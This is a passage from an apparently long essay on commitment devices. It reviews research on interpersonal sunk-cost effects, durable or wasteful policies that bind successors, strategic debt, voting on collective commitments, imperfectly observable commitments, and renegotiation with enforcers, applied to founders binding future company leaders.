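### Experiments with other people's money

Psychologists used to recommend countering escalation by having one person make the first decision and another make the next, because the second person would have no earlier choice to justify. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) suspected that this would fail if the second person felt connected to the first. They mention Lyndon Johnson, who inherited John Kennedy's commitment of 16,000 troops to Vietnam and had increased it to 537,000 by late in his presidency. They acknowledge that the increase had many other causes.

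In their first experiment, 55 students read about a young man who had played the part of a company's financial vice-president. He had invested $5 million in one of its two divisions, which then did worse than the other for five years. The students took over his job and divided another $10 million between the two divisions. Some were told to imagine his thoughts and feelings, and the rest were told to stay objective. The first group gave more to the failing division, by 0.58 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect.

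A second experiment asked 54 students to review an employee who had performed badly. Those who had taken the point of view of the manager who hired him gave him 0.59 standard deviations more pay and holiday. In the third experiment, 33 economics students wrote about working either with other people or alone, then faced the same investment problem as in the first experiment. Those who had written about working with others gave 0.96 standard deviations more to the failing division, although they knew nothing about the person who had chosen it. They also felt worse about themselves when they learned how badly the division had done.

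These samples are small, and the first two results only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. The published article by Gunia and colleagues contains a fourth experiment. Kellogg (2009), the business school where two of the researchers worked, reported their advice that companies leave such decisions to a completely unrelated outsider. Founders who want their spending to influence later leaders should presumably choose successors who identify with them.

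Christopher Olivola objected that Gunia and colleagues had not properly tested whether people honour other people's sunk costs. Everyone in a given experiment learned of the same earlier decision, so the results can't show whether a large past cost has more influence than a small one. Olivola made that comparison in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018), which reports eight experiments with 6,076 participants.

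*How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes some of the scenarios that participants were asked to imagine. In one, they were full after a few bites of a very rich cake, which a friend had bought either for $15 at a local bakery or for $60 at one 45 minutes away. In another, friends had accidentally booked them on two trips for the same weekend. In scenarios like these, people were more likely to finish the cake or take the trip they liked less if it had cost someone else more.

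Olivola found no sign that it mattered how close participants were to the person who had paid, or whether that person would see them honour the cost. One experiment compared a friend, a colleague and a stranger. These results fit Arkes and Blumer's earlier work, which found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the sunk-cost effect. They fit less well with Gunia and colleagues' findings, although describing someone as a friend may not lead people to adopt that friend's point of view. Olivola's samples were far larger, so his finding deserves more weight. But his strangers were not opponents, and a hostile successor would probably see the predecessor as closer to one.

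Later experiments support Olivola's basic result. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four preregistered experiments with 1,481 participants. Participants honoured other people's investments even when they could put the resource to another use, so a wish to save those investments from being in vain can't fully explain the effect.

Much of this research asks people to imagine a decision, a weakness that Sgroi and co-authors also find in studies of people's own sunk costs. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two experiments in which people made actual choices, and they still tended to persist after a partner had invested. But finishing a slice of cake is a small concession, and a founder cannot use any of these experiments to estimate how large *w* would be for an executive with £10 million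 at stake.

### Which successors would feel the pull

A dislike of waste can also work against a promise. Suppose the data company had spent £200 million collecting the data, in addition to its £50 million gift. A chief executive with a *w* of 0.08 would feel a pull worth £4 million towards keeping the promise and one of £16 million towards using the data. The executives in Guenzel's study held on to businesses they had bought, and the same tendency would make leaders more reluctant to keep a promise that required them to abandon an expensive project.

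An earlier cost probably has the most influence on the leader who incurred it. She may want to justify her decision, and Nozick's device works best for someone who knows her own habits. Even so, an effect of 8 or 9 per cent on the rate of sales suggests that the cost would make a difference mainly in close cases.

If Guenzel's results carry over from acquisitions to promises, they suggest a pull at least half as strong for a chosen heir. It might be stronger for an heir who identifies with the founders, who is also the successor most likely to accept Kelly's reason. Promoting an insider doesn't guarantee this. In *The Impact of CEO Successor Origin on Corporate Divestiture Scale and Scope*, Chiu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) say earlier evidence is inconclusive on whether outsiders change more than insiders, partly because outsiders often lack the company knowledge they need to make changes.

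A hostile replacement would probably feel very little obligation to honour what the founders spent. Olivola's results for strangers suggest that such a leader might not be completely indifferent, but she has come to reverse the founders' policy and has no wish to vindicate them. If shareholders resented the £50 million gift, she could use its size to argue that the founders were reckless and that the company should abandon their promise.

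## Inefficient policies chosen to constrain a successor

A leader who can't count on her successor to dislike waste can instead choose a policy that is expensive to undo. For example, a mayor who wants her city to have public transport could run buses or build a light railway. Buses would be cheaper, but the next mayor could cancel a bus route more easily than he could remove railway tracks. If she expects to lose the next election to someone who wouldn't fund either, she may build the railway even though she knows it is worse value.

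The economist Amihai Glazer made the general argument in *Politics and the Choice of Durability* (1989). As Glazer and Proost summarise it in *Capital-Intensive Projects Induce More Effort Than Labor-Intensive Projects* (2008), a government that is unsure whether its successors will support a programme will favour durable projects.

### The price of durability

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Glazer. Suppose the mayor values public transport at £10 million for each term that the city has it. Buses cost £6 million a term. A railway lasts two terms and costs £13 million, which the city pays at the start. Over two terms, the buses would yield a surplus of £8 million and the railway £7 million, so choosing the railway would waste £1 million.

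Let *q* be the probability that the mayor keeps control for the second term. If she loses, her opponent will stop paying for buses. Buses therefore give her 4 now and another 4 only if she wins, or 4 + 4*q* on average, while the railway gives her 7 whoever wins. She prefers the railway when 7 > 4 + 4*q*, or when *q* is below 0.75. If she has an even chance of re-election, the railway gives her 7 and buses give her 6 on average.

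The extra £1 million is in effect an insurance premium. With buses, she has a 1 − *q* chance of losing a surplus worth £4 million, so the premium is worth paying whenever it is less than (1 − *q*) × £4 million. This limits how much waste she will accept. If the railway cost £15 million, she would build it only if her chance of winning were below one in four. At £16 million or more, she wouldn't build it even if she were certain to lose.

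The example assumes that the mayor cares about what happens after she leaves office. Glazer and Proost suggest that she might because she will still live in the city and may own property there. The example also ignores any preference for benefits that come sooner.

The outcome also depends on how much the opponent values public transport. If he values it at £2 million a term, he won't pay £6 million for buses, but he has no reason to close a railway that costs nothing to run. If drivers and electricity cost £3 million a term, he would stop the trains, even though the tracks would remain.

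Finally, the example assumes that the mayor treats the entire bill as her own. Suppose the city borrows, so that half of the £13 million falls due in the second term, and she doesn't care about the city's budget after she leaves office. The railway is then worth 20 − 6.5 − 6.5*q* to her, and she prefers it whenever *q* is below about 0.90. A leader who can leave part of the bill to her successor will choose the wasteful version even when she is very likely to stay.

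A determined opponent might also tear up the tracks. Glazer and Proost (2008) point out in *Signaling Commitment by Excessive Spending* that a government can undo even a finished investment. It can restore parkland that it cleared for a road, or refuse to license a completed nuclear power station and encase the reactor in concrete. If the new mayor would gain £5 million from using the street for cars and removing the tracks would cost £3 million, he will remove them, whatever the city paid for the railway. The railway's durability restrains him only if it raises *R*, the cost of breaking the commitment, and only by that amount.

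The new mayor may not need to remove anything, since he could keep the railway and run one train a day. Glazer (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Government*, quotes the biblical story of Esther, who begs the Persian king to withdraw an order for the massacre of the Jews. The king replies that nobody can withdraw an edict that bears his seal. The first edict therefore stays in force, but it does not settle what happens, because a second edict allows the Jews to gather and defend themselves.

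Durability also encourages careful planning, a benefit not counted in the £1 million of waste. Planning good routes is tedious, and because a mayor can replan bus routes at any time, each mayor is tempted to leave the work to the next. Railway routes have to be right at the start. In Glazer and Proost's model, suppose good routes are worth £1 million a term and the mayor discounts each later term by 20 per cent. She would plan a railway properly even if the effort cost her almost £6 million, but would be certain to plan bus routes properly only if it cost less than £1 million. A founder who knows that nobody can easily amend her arrangements later has the same reason to plan them carefully.

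### Debt left to an opponent

A leader can also restrain a successor by leaving less money to spend. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows that a higher-spending government will replace it. It can cut taxes and borrow, so that its successor has to raise taxes to service the debt. Taxes do more economic damage the higher they go, so raising each further pound for public spending then does more damage than it would have without the debt.

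Suppose the conservatives would spend £100 million a year and their opponents £140 million. Faced with the debt the conservatives left, the opponents might settle for £120 million. Persson and Svensson show that spending ends up between the levels that the two governments would choose if each were always in power. But the borrowing makes taxes too low now and too high later. Conservatives borrow for this purpose only if they are "stubborn", which roughly means that they care more about holding spending down than about the harm from badly timed taxes. A left-wing government that expects a thrifty successor has the opposite incentive. It raises taxes and pays off debt to encourage its successor to spend more.

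*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, reaches a different conclusion because its parties disagree about what to buy. Suppose one party cares only about defence and the other only about welfare. The defence party borrows £100 million and spends it on defence. If it stays in power, it will have to cut defence later to repay the loan. If it loses, its opponents will have to cut welfare, which the defence party doesn't mind. At even odds, the expected cut to defence is therefore only £50 million. The same reasoning applies to the welfare party, so in this theory both parties borrow more when they expect to lose, whereas in Persson and Svensson's only the right-wing party does.

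The two theories therefore predict different behaviour from the left. Pettersson Lidbom (1997) tested them on Swedish local governments in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*. His data covered 277 municipalities over seven elections between 1976 and 1994. All of them voted on the same day under the same rules, and most had a clearly left-wing or right-wing majority. He estimated each government's chance of defeat partly from how often power had changed hands in its municipality.

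He found that a right-wing government certain of defeat accumulated about 15 per cent more debt than one certain of staying in power, or 1,654 kronor per resident (roughly $270 in 1991 prices). A left-wing government certain of defeat accumulated about 11 per cent less. Persson and Svensson had predicted this pattern.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. When Pettersson Lidbom measured a government's chance of defeat by whether it went on to lose, the estimate for the right fell to 577 kronor, though the estimate for the left barely changed. Municipalities where power often changes hands may also differ in other lasting ways that affect borrowing, but he tested for such differences and found no sign of them. In a companion study, he compared each municipality only with itself over time. Governments that won re-election had increased debt by 6 or 7 per cent in the election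 year, whether they were left-wing or right-wing. Right-wing governments that lost had increased it by 12 per cent, and left-wing governments that lost had increased it by 1.5 per cent.

He knew of four earlier studies, which used American data or compared rich countries, and none had found systematic evidence of strategic debt. He thought this unsurprising because the American federal government holds few elections and national institutions vary too much to compare easily.

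The Swedish figures suggest that outgoing governments behaved as if debt would restrain their opponents, but Pettersson Lidbom did not measure how much less those opponents spent as a result. He found that about 70 per cent of a municipality's debt carried over from one election to the next, so successors didn't quickly clear it. Debt is a promising restraint because it is owed to outsiders, so a new government can't cancel it by a vote, as it can its predecessor's policies.

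### Turnover and public works

If Glazer is right about durability, politicians who expect to leave soon should build more. Uppal and Glazer tested this in *Legislative Turnover, Fiscal Policy, and Economic Growth* (2011), using data from the 50 American states between 1980 and 2007. They measured turnover as the percentage of legislators who were new after each election. Because voters may remove legislators over how they spend, Uppal and Glazer focused on turnover caused by term limits and redrawn district boundaries.

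Uppal and Glazer (2015) found that higher turnover among state legislators increased capital spending. According to Glazer's 2021 slides, term limits typically raised turnover by about 25 percentage points, which increased capital spending by 0.2 per cent of state income. Capital spending averaged only about 1 per cent of state income, so this was an increase of around a fifth. The published paper says only that the extra spending "may be designed to constrain future governments". That caution is justified, because turnover also raised taxes and reduced long-term growth, which would fit legislators who were merely short-sighted.

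Other evidence is mixed. Uppal's work on Indian states found that turnover shifted money from public investment to current spending. Glazer's slides also report a study by Mark Crain and Lisa Oakley in which states with a more volatile electorate had more public capital, as his argument implies. But states that let governors serve unlimited terms had about $40 more public capital per resident than states with term limits, contrary to his argument. *Durable Policy, Political Accountability, and Active Waste* (Callander and Raiha, 2017) presents a model in which governments that answer to voters invest too little in durable policy and deliberately waste money on projects they never carry out.

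A wasteful policy is weak evidence that someone was trying to bind a successor. Politicians may build an unnecessary road because it is a less conspicuous way to reward a contractor than handing him cash. Some economists have also argued that a badly designed tax restrains later spending because raising money through it does so much harm. Such a tax would bind a successor whether or not its designers intended it to.

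### Agencies built to resist their next masters

The political scientist Terry Moe applied similar reasoning to government agencies in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). Suppose consumer groups have enough influence this year to get a product safety agency created. They don't own it, and after the next election their opponents may appoint its head. If the agency is powerful and flexible, those opponents could use it for their own purposes or quietly stop it from doing anything.

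The consumer groups therefore try to protect the agency from future politicians when they create it. They replace discretion with detailed instructions, set deadlines that courts can enforce, and give decisions to professionals whom politicians can't easily replace. This makes the agency slower and clumsier. It also restricts the groups' own allies, who can't tell the agency to do something sensible that the rules don't provide for. Moe argued that the groups may knowingly accept this because they would rather have a clumsy agency that keeps pursuing their aims than an efficient one that their opponents can redirect.

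Opponents usually have enough votes to demand some say in the design, and they would like the agency to fail. The 1970 American workplace safety law gave enforcement to the Labor Department, appeals to a separate commission and research to an institute in another department. Moe thought such compromises helped explain why American agencies are so badly structured. His evidence was a set of agency histories, and it is hard to tell from them whether a structure was meant to protect an agency, meant to sabotage it, or simply the result of muddle. The same difficulty would arise in a company. If a founder and a sceptical investor negotiate a committee to guard the founder's promise, some of its cumbersome procedures may be there to stop it from working.

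Leaders sometimes try to influence who succeeds them instead of constraining what the successor can do. In his slides, Glazer gives the example of James Michael Curley, a mayor of Boston whose extreme policies encouraged opponents to move away. Such policies harm the city, but the remaining voters are more likely to choose a mayor with the same views. A founder who makes a company unpleasant for employees who reject its mission may achieve something similar, though the company would lose some good employees.

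### Spending too much in order to be believed

Some projects work only if outsiders invest before the leader makes a final decision. In their paper on excessive spending, Glazer and Proost ask how a leader who really intends to go ahead can convince those outsiders. Suppose a convention centre would cost a council £60 million and be worth £100 million to the city, provided that a hotel company builds next door first. A keen council has an 80 per cent chance of still wanting the centre when it makes its final decision, compared with 50 per cent for a lukewarm one. The hotel company will build only if it thinks the council is keen.

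The council can commit money in advance that it will lose if it cancels. If a lukewarm council committed £40 million, it would have an even chance of paying the remaining £20 million and getting a centre worth £100 million. That chance is worth the £40 million it committed, so it would gain nothing. A keen council would come out £24 million ahead. A keen council can therefore commit slightly more than £40 million, which a lukewarm one wouldn't copy.

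If the lukewarm council had a 70 per cent chance of wanting the centre, it would gain even from committing the full £60 million. To distinguish itself, the keen council would have to commit just over £70 million to a building that needs only £60 million. Glazer and Proost call this "outrageous" waste, and think it may explain some gold-plating in public projects.

None of this spending changes the 80 per cent. Glazer and Proost write that early spending "signals, but does not necessarily commit", and the signal gives information only about the council that did the spending.

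They then add a second effect that does influence successors. Suppose conditions worsen and the centre is now worth only £30 million. No council would start a £60 million building for that, but any council would finish one that needed only another £20 million, even a new council that had never wanted the centre. Money that reduces the cost of finishing can therefore influence a successor, whereas the last £10 million in the gold-plated version cannot, because there is nothing left to finish.

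The strength of the signal also depends on where the money comes from. A council that promises to spend the tolls from a new road on that road shows very little commitment, since there will be no tolls if it never builds the road. A petrol tax set aside for the road is a better signal because drivers pay it whether or not the road is built. Similarly, a company that promises to spend part of a future product's profits on making it safe has committed nothing that it would lose by cancelling the product.

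### When the voters will still be in charge

In the cases so far, one person has chosen the restraint, but companies and legislatures often have to agree on one by voting. Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016) found in *Collective Commitment* that voting can defeat the purpose of the restraint. Their example involves three equal groups of voters, but a board of three directors would have the same problem.

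The board is deciding whether to launch a limited product. There is an even chance that a full version will be feasible, in which case the board will vote again on whether to expand. The cautious director values the limited version at 1 and the full version at −2. The keen director values them at 2 and 3. The third director thinks the limited version is worse than nothing and values it at −2, but values the full version at 1. Their average payoffs from each plan are as follows.

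| Plan | Cautious | Keen | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch and never expand | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Launch and expand if feasible | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

If the board launches and the full version proves feasible, the keen and all-or-nothing directors will vote to expand. The cautious and all-or-nothing directors foresee this, expect to lose 0.5 each, and vote against launching. Yet the cautious and keen directors would both be better off if the board launched and bound itself never to expand.

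The cautious and keen directors have the votes to do it. But the all-or-nothing director can offer the keen director a different commitment, to expand if feasible, which both of them prefer. The cautious director can then point out to the all-or-nothing director that they would both do better by not launching at all. The board is then back where it began, and the cautious and keen directors can start again.

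Roessler and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a majority prefers a plan to what would happen without a commitment, the plan must include a decision that the majority of the day would oppose, or it would have happened anyway. A majority would prefer the same plan with the last such decision changed to the one that the majority of the day would want. Repeating this step, working backwards, eventually turns the plan into the outcome that the group would have reached without committing. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and if any plan beats all the others, it must be the uncommitted outcome. This is true even if a commitment costs nothing and everyone is certain that it will hold.

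This result extends well beyond majority voting, under a condition that Roessler and colleagues call power consistency. If two plans differ only in a decision that the company will make in 2030, the condition requires that whoever could settle that decision in 2030 can also settle the choice between the plans today. Allowing people to commit is no clear improvement when this condition holds, but when it fails, there are always some preferences for which a commitment would beat every alternative.

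A collective commitment is most useful when the people who will hold power later have no say in it. This is the case when a government binds its successors or a generation ignores those not yet born. Ulysses' later self likewise had no say when he arranged to be tied to the mast. A founder who controls the board today and expects to lose that control can therefore gain from a commitment. She may be unable to make one if the investors who will later control the company already have the votes to block it.

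Groups can sometimes avoid this cycle by ruling out plans that single any of them out. Roessler and colleagues discuss a reform that will benefit one of three groups, though nobody yet knows which. Every group expects to gain if the reform is permanent, but once the beneficiary is known, the other two will vote to repeal it. A commitment to keep the reform whichever group benefits can lose to a commitment to repeal it only if the first group benefits, because the second and third groups prefer the latter. If the groups may consider only plans that treat them all alike, permanent reform wins.

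People may not keep a rule they agreed on behind a veil of ignorance. Tabellini and Alesina, in *Voting on the Budget Deficit*, find that a balanced budget is best for voters who don't yet know which of them will be in the majority, but that a balanced-budget amendment doesn't survive under majority rule. Once people know who is in power, the majority may prefer a deficit.

### From governments to companies

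Glazer and Proost think companies have milder commitment problems than governments because companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce, and because outsiders can predict a company's behaviour from its profit motive. Enforceable contracts do help a founder who wants to bind her successors, but predictability may not, because outsiders can also predict that a profit-seeking successor will break any promise that costs more to keep than to break.

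For Glazer's argument to apply to a company, the founder's arrangement has to outlast her control, and undoing it has to leave the successor worse off. Outsiders can change how much he would lose by undoing it. According to Glazer's slides, American car makers responded to concern about smog in southern California by agreeing in 1955 to share any patents on emissions equipment without royalties, so that none of them could profit from inventing any. A regulator who demanded clean cars would have had to halt the sale of new ones, a threat too drastic to be credible. In 1963, California passed a law that would require emission controls a year after the state had certified two practical and affordable devices. Equipment manufacturers, who could still profit from inventing such devices, set out to develop them, and in 1964 the car makers announced that they would fit the controls.

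An inefficient policy also constrains a successor better when the founder pays for it up front than when it adds to running costs. Suppose a founder promises not to sell customers' records and stores them in a way that makes them hard to sell. A successor could earn £10 million by selling them but would first have to spend £11 million rebuilding the system, so he leaves it alone. That remains true if the founder paid for the awkward design in advance. But if the design also adds £2 million a year to running costs, a successor who expects to stay for five years would save a further £10 million by replacing it. He would then gain £20 million by spending £11 million, so the waste meant to protect the promise gives him enough reason to break it.

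A mayor spreads the cost of her railway over all the city's taxpayers. A founder who owns the whole company pays for all the waste herself, but one who controls the board with only a tenth of the shares pays a tenth of it, which puts her much closer to the mayor's position. The other shareholders pay the rest, and unlike taxpayers they can sell to someone who promises to stop the waste. If the arrangement lowers the company's market value by more than it would cost to undo, a bidder can profit by buying the company and undoing it, in which case the founder's precaution will have brought in the hostile successor it was meant to restrain.

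## Who must see the commitment, and who can waive it

The ropes would have held Ulysses whether or not the Sirens knew about them, but the $5,000 bet made by Schelling's house buyer could bring the price down only if the seller knew about it. If the seller hasn't heard of the bet and holds out for $19,000, the buyer can no longer afford to agree. He walks away and misses the $1,000 he would have gained by buying the house without the bet.

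A founder therefore has to decide whose behaviour she is trying to change. If she only wants to restrain her successor, the commitment can stay private. Suppose the data company signs a confidential contract under which it will owe a charity £12 million if it ever sells its customers' data. A new chief executive who could make £10 million from a sale will drop the idea when he finds the contract, even if no customer or competitor has heard of it. (For now, assume that the charity would insist on its money.) If the founder also hopes that a competitor will stop selling data once it no longer fears being undercut by her company, the competitor has to know about the contract and believe that the company and the charity won't quietly cancel it.

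Even a private commitment has to be known to a few people. The successor has to know about the penalty before she decides, and somebody who can enforce it has to find out if she breaks the promise.

### A first move that rivals see imperfectly

Theories of commitment usually assume that rivals see the first move perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) asked what happens if they see it almost perfectly. The payoffs below come from his example, as Turocy (2016) sets it out in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. To illustrate them, suppose an established firm builds a large or a small plant, and a rival either yields by producing little or competes by producing more. The established firm's payoff comes first in each pair.

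| | Rival yields | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| Large plant | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Small plant | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two firms choose at the same time, the established firm does better with the small plant whatever the rival does. The rival can work this out, so it competes, and each firm gets 4. If the established firm builds first and the rival can see the plant, the rival does better to yield to a large plant (2 against 1) and to compete against a small one (4 against 3). The established firm would then get 5 with the large plant and 4 with the small one, so it builds the large plant and gets 1 more than when both firms choose at the same time.

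Now suppose the rival can't see the plant and relies on a report that is right 99 times in 100. The rival can't reasonably be certain that the established firm will build the large plant. If it were certain, it would dismiss any report of a small plant as one of the rare mistakes and yield anyway. The established firm would then rather build the small plant and collect 6.

The other firm can be certain that the plant will be small. It then competes regardless of the report, so the established firm gets 4 from a small plant and only 3 from a large one, and builds small as expected. This is the game's only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning the only pair of plans that involve no random choices and that neither firm would want to change on its own. The established firm therefore loses the advantage of moving first, even if the report is right 999 times in 1,000.

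Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on ruling out plans that involve chance. If the firms may randomise and the report is accurate enough, the same game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation.

In Bagwell's example with a 99 per cent accurate report, the established firm builds the large plant 99 times in 100. Over 10,000 games, it builds 9,900 large plants, of which 99 are misreported as small, and 100 small plants, of which 99 are reported correctly. A report of a small plant is therefore right exactly half the time, and the rival expects 2.5 whether it yields or competes. It competes after about 51 per cent of such reports, which makes the established firm indifferent between the two plants. The established firm earns 4.99 on average, so it loses almost nothing to the noise.

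Turocy computed every equilibrium of this game and found that the favourable one exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time. In a third equilibrium, however, the established firm builds the large plant only once in 100 games. The mathematics doesn't determine which of the three the firms will reach.

Van Damme and Hurkens argued that rational players should settle on the outcome that favours the first mover. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, were less sure. They studied a simplified version of the game in which large populations of players gradually learn or copy successful strategies. Only one of the learning processes they examined always preserved the first mover's advantage, and they considered its assumptions about what players know somewhat unrealistic. Under all the others the advantage could disappear, and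 in typical cases that was the only possible result.

The reply also has limits outside this example. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended it to games with many players, though not for every possible set of payoffs. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) found that the reply fails when the first mover must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

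### Experiments with unreliable reports

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's claim by having students at Humboldt University in Berlin play a game much like his. A leader who committed earned 4.80 Deutschmarks if the follower gave way, and 3.20 if neither did anything bold. In the noisy versions, the leader wrote her choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false report of her choice on the outside. The follower read the report, made his decision, and only then opened the envelope.

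Nobody met the same opponent twice. The table shows how many leaders committed themselves.

| Accuracy of the report | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (5 rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% (5 rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% (5 rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% (10 rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Leaders in the noisy versions learned to commit, although Bagwell's equilibrium predicts that they would learn not to. Followers generally treated the report as accurate, and gave way after all but 16 of the 212 reports of a commitment. Leaders noticed this and took advantage of it. (Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders with perfect reports stopped committing out of boredom.) The published article, also called *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

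The first-round results are less reassuring, and they are probably the better guide to a company that makes a major promise once. When one report in ten was false, most leaders did not commit at first. They started committing after several rounds of seeing exactly how followers responded, and a founder rarely gets that kind of practice.

### Rivals who have to pay to look

A competitor may be able to learn exactly what a company has promised only by paying lawyers to read its contracts. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games even a small cost of checking makes the commitment worthless. The reasoning is similar to Bagwell's: a rival who is certain what she would find won't pay to check, and a leader who knows that nobody will check has no reason to do what the rival expects.

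Morgan and Vardy had already tested this in the laboratory, in *An Experimental Study of Commitment in Stackelberg Games with Observation Costs* (2004). Commitment kept most of its value when observing it cost little, but lost that value when observing it cost a lot. As in Huck and Müller's experiment with students, a small imperfection in observation reduced that value much less than the pure-strategy theory predicted.

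Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) argue in *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment* that people are almost never certain what someone else has done, since they may doubt that person's motives or good sense. They are therefore usually willing to pay something to find out, which gives the first mover a reason to act as though others will find out.

In their example, the leader gets 7 by committing if the rival gives way. If he only pretends to commit, he gets 6 from a rival who can tell and 10 from one who can't and gives way by mistake. If he doesn't know which kind of rival he faces, but there is a three in four chance that the rival can tell, pretending also earns him 7 on average. At that chance or higher, he may as well commit. A company can therefore have reason to commit even if it knows only that competitors are probably watching.

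A commitment's value also depends on what rivals can see. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan compares rivals who can pay to learn how hard the leader tried with rivals who can pay to learn how effective the effort was. If rivals can see only effort, any cost of looking destroys the commitment's value. If they can see effectiveness, the commitment keeps its full value as long as the cost is small. For example, a rival may be able to predict how much a company will spend on security but still have good reason to find out whether its security works.

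In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse 2024), the rival chooses how accurate a report to buy. An equilibrium then exists that preserves all of the commitment's value, although it again requires chance. Together, these results suggest that publicity can be imperfect, but it must be easy to use and outsiders must be uncertain enough to use it.

### Contracts that nobody else can read

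Companies often try to influence competitors through the contracts they give their managers. Suppose an owner pays her manager for sales instead of profit. He will produce more than a profit-seeking manager would, and a rival that has read his contract may cut back. If the rival can't read the contract, it can't respond to a change in the terms, so the owner would do better to pay the manager for profit. The rival expects this and doesn't cut back.

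Michael Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) found that hidden contracts generally fail to commit the owner when she could easily have given the manager her own aims. They can still have an effect when that would have been difficult. For example, a manager who hates risk may demand a mostly fixed salary, which gives him little reason to chase profit. A rival who knows this about managers in general can predict how he will behave without seeing his contract.

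Publishing the contract doesn't fully solve the problem, because the owner and manager could cancel it in a side letter. The rival therefore has to judge whether they would want to. Similarly, a frontier developer's published safety framework is of limited use to competitors if the company can privately exempt itself.

### Why the enforcer may let the company off

The data company's new chief executive could get out of its confidential contract by paying the charity to cancel it. The £12 million penalty for breaking the contract is larger than the £10 million the company would make from the sale, but the charity gets nothing if she keeps the promise. If she offers the charity £5 million to cancel the contract, the company can make the sale and keep the other £5 million. Both would be better off than if she kept the promise, so the charity will probably agree. Economists call this renegotiation,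 in which those who could enforce a commitment agree to release or rewrite it.

Raising the penalty to £100 million wouldn't help, since the company would never have to pay it. Let *H* be the harm to the enforcer if the company broke its promise. A release gains the company *T* and harms the enforcer by *H*, so whenever *T* is greater than *H*, some payment from the company to the enforcer would leave both better off. The cost of breaking the promise, *R*, affects how much the company might have to pay for its release, but not whether such a payment exists.

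The charity's *H* was zero. Suppose the founder had instead given the right to the £12 million to an association of customers who would lose £15 million in all if the company sold their data. The company's £10 million gain wouldn't be enough to compensate them, so the promise would hold. It would fail if the gain grew to £50 million. It would also fail if the association's officers could negotiate the release and keep the money, because the harm would then fall on customers who had no say.

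Other arrangements could make a release less likely. The contract could forbid the enforcer to accept anything in return for one, although a grateful company may find a way to reward it anyway. Or the contract could give every customer a separate right to enforce the promise, so that the company would have to persuade thousands of people, any of whom could refuse. A professional enforcer might also refuse to protect its reputation. If 20 companies each pay it £1 million a year to police their promises, it would be foolish to lose that income by selling one release for £5 million.

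An enforcer can benefit from waiving a commitment without receiving money. A director may want the chief executive to reappoint her, or an official may want the company to keep jobs in his town. The commitment is weakest when a board can waive its own policy, because the company then needs nobody else's consent.

### When renegotiation breaks down

Mathias Dewatripont asked whether contracts with outsiders can survive this problem in *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988). He considered an established firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. The contract might promise redundancy pay so generous that the firm would rather keep producing than cut back. But once the competitor has arrived, the firm and its workers may both gain by rewriting the contract, and a competitor that foresees this won't be put off.

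Dewatripont found that the contract can still deter the competitor if the firm later learns something its workers don't know. When the firm asks for a concession, the workers can't tell whether it needs one. A healthy firm would also ask for any concession they would make to a struggling one, so they may refuse both.

Suppose the data company's chief executive knows whether selling the data would cost the customers £3 million or £40 million, while their association thinks the two are equally likely. If everyone knew that the harm was £3 million, the association would release her for, say, £6 million. But she would make the same offer if the harm were £40 million, so the association still expects an average harm of £21.5 million. She can't offer more than the £10 million she expects to make, so it turns her down in both cases.

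Because the association doesn't trust her, the promise holds even when breaking it would leave everyone better off. A founder therefore has to choose how much an enforcer should know. The enforcer needs to know enough to detect a breach, but the more it knows about what a breach would cost, the more easily it can agree a price for allowing one.

### Commitments that harden as a deadline approaches

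In practice, a company's commitment is usually a matter of degree. EPFL's *New Journal Article on the Value of Commitment* points out that people can reverse almost any announced decision, but nearly always lose something by doing so, if only some self-confidence. In the bargaining models that Chlass and Miettinen summarise, when everyone knows what each side would lose by backing down, the parties typically still reach an efficient agreement, and their commitments affect only how they divide the gains.

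*A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (2008), by Guillermo Caruana and Liran Einav, explains commitment as a result of the cost of changing one's mind. Earlier models assumed that one player could move first and bind herself. In this model, both players announce what they intend to do by a deadline. They may change their plans as often as they like, but each change has a cost, which rises as the deadline approaches.

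Suppose two companies have each announced that they will launch competing products on 1 December. A company that launches alone will earn £10 million, but if both launch, each will lose £4 million. Cancelling is cheap in January, but contracts with suppliers and advertisers gradually make it more expensive. By June, cancelling would cost the first company more than £4 million, while the second company won't reach that point until September.

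From June, the first company will launch whatever its competitor does, because withdrawing would cost more than the £4 million it could lose by launching. The second company can still withdraw for less than £4 million, so it does. If it foresees this in January, it will never announce a launch. The first company wins because its withdrawal costs rise sooner, regardless of which company announced first.

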